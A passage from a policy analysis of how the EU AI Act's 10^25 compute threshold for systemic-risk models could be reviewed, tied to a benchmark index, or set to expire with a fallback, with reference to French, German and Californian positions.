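A review could still end with no change, so the Commission should have to publish its reasons. Higher scores don't show whether the threshold should go up or down, so officials would need to look at how much computation the newest models used and what the smaller ones could do. They would need data from developers, and staff to analyse it.

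The law would also depend on whoever runs the index. A private research group can change its method or stop publishing, and companies have more reason to dispute a benchmark once it has legal consequences. The AI Office could maintain an official index, but then the body that has to carry out the review would control the measurement that triggers it. Using two independent indices would reduce that problem but would lead to more arguments about which one is right.

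### Thresholds that expire

An expiry date would put more pressure on the Commission, because leaving the threshold alone would no longer be the easiest choice. For example, the 10^25 threshold could lapse after three years unless the Commission renewed or replaced it. France, which wanted an update by August 2025, would then have had a fixed date for a decision.

The July 2026 amendments suggest that such deadlines get lawmakers to act, though Parliament and the Council met theirs by postponing the duties. An expiring threshold could also weaken the rules. If it lapsed without a replacement, the law would no longer presume that any model poses systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate each one individually. A developer that wanted lighter rules would then only have to prevent agreement on a new threshold.

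Legislators could avoid this by choosing a stricter fallback. If the threshold fell to 10^24 whenever the Commission missed the date, developers would have a strong reason to help it finish on time. The fallback would hurt small companies most, because the largest developers already follow the stricter rules. France and Germany would therefore probably oppose it.

A milder version would keep the number in force but require the Commission to publish its reasons every two years for keeping it. California's yearly recommendations on its own definitions are similar.
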